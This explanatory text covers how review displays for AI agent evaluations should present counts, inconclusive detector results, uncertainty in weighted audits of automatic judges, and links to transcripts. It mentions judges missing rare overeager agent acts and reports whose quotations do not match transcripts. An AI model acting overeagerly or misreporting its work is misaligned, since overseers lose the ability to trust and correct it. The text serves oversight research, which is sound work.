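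A review display should show counts and exclusions together. In a small pilot in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the model nemotron-3-ultra answered 20 of 30 arithmetic problems correctly and ran out of steps on the other ten. Its accuracy was 67% if unfinished runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Showing "20 correct, 0 wrong, 10 unfinished" is clearer than either percentage.

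Displays also need to show when a detector's result is inconclusive. In that study, researchers sometimes made the agents' calculator return wrong answers and used a detector to check whether the errors affected later work. For the model gpt-oss-20b, the result was inconclusive in 12 of 17 cases. Counting those cases as "no effect" would have made the model look more reliable than the evidence showed. The study's viewer shows each label with its evidence, whether the question applied to that run, and any correction by a person. It keeps the original label after a correction, so reviewers can see how often people disagree with the detector.

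When a display uses a weighted sample to estimate how well a judge catches rare acts, it should show the interval around the estimate, or just the raw counts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes a check of three automatic judges. For each judge, a person read four runs it had flagged, three it had not and three borderline ones, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all the runs. This can expose a badly faulty judge, which was the aim, but the weights make estimates for rare acts very unstable. Suppose that a reviewer of the invented set reads 100 of the 205 flagged transcripts and finds two real cases, then reads 100 of the 19,795 unflagged ones. If the reviewer finds no real cases in the unflagged sample, the estimated hit rate is 100%. If the reviewer finds one, it represents about 198 cases, and the estimate falls to 2%.

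Links to transcripts matter even when the display already shows a quotation. Manglik and colleagues checked reports on two benchmarks and found that all 951 cited transcripts existed, but only 62% of the quotations on one benchmark and 41% on the other matched the transcript word for word. The rest may have been fair paraphrases, but a reviewer would have to open the transcript to find out. A display also can't make up for a poor scanner, so CAISI and its partners recommend testing and revising scanners repeatedly before relying on their results.
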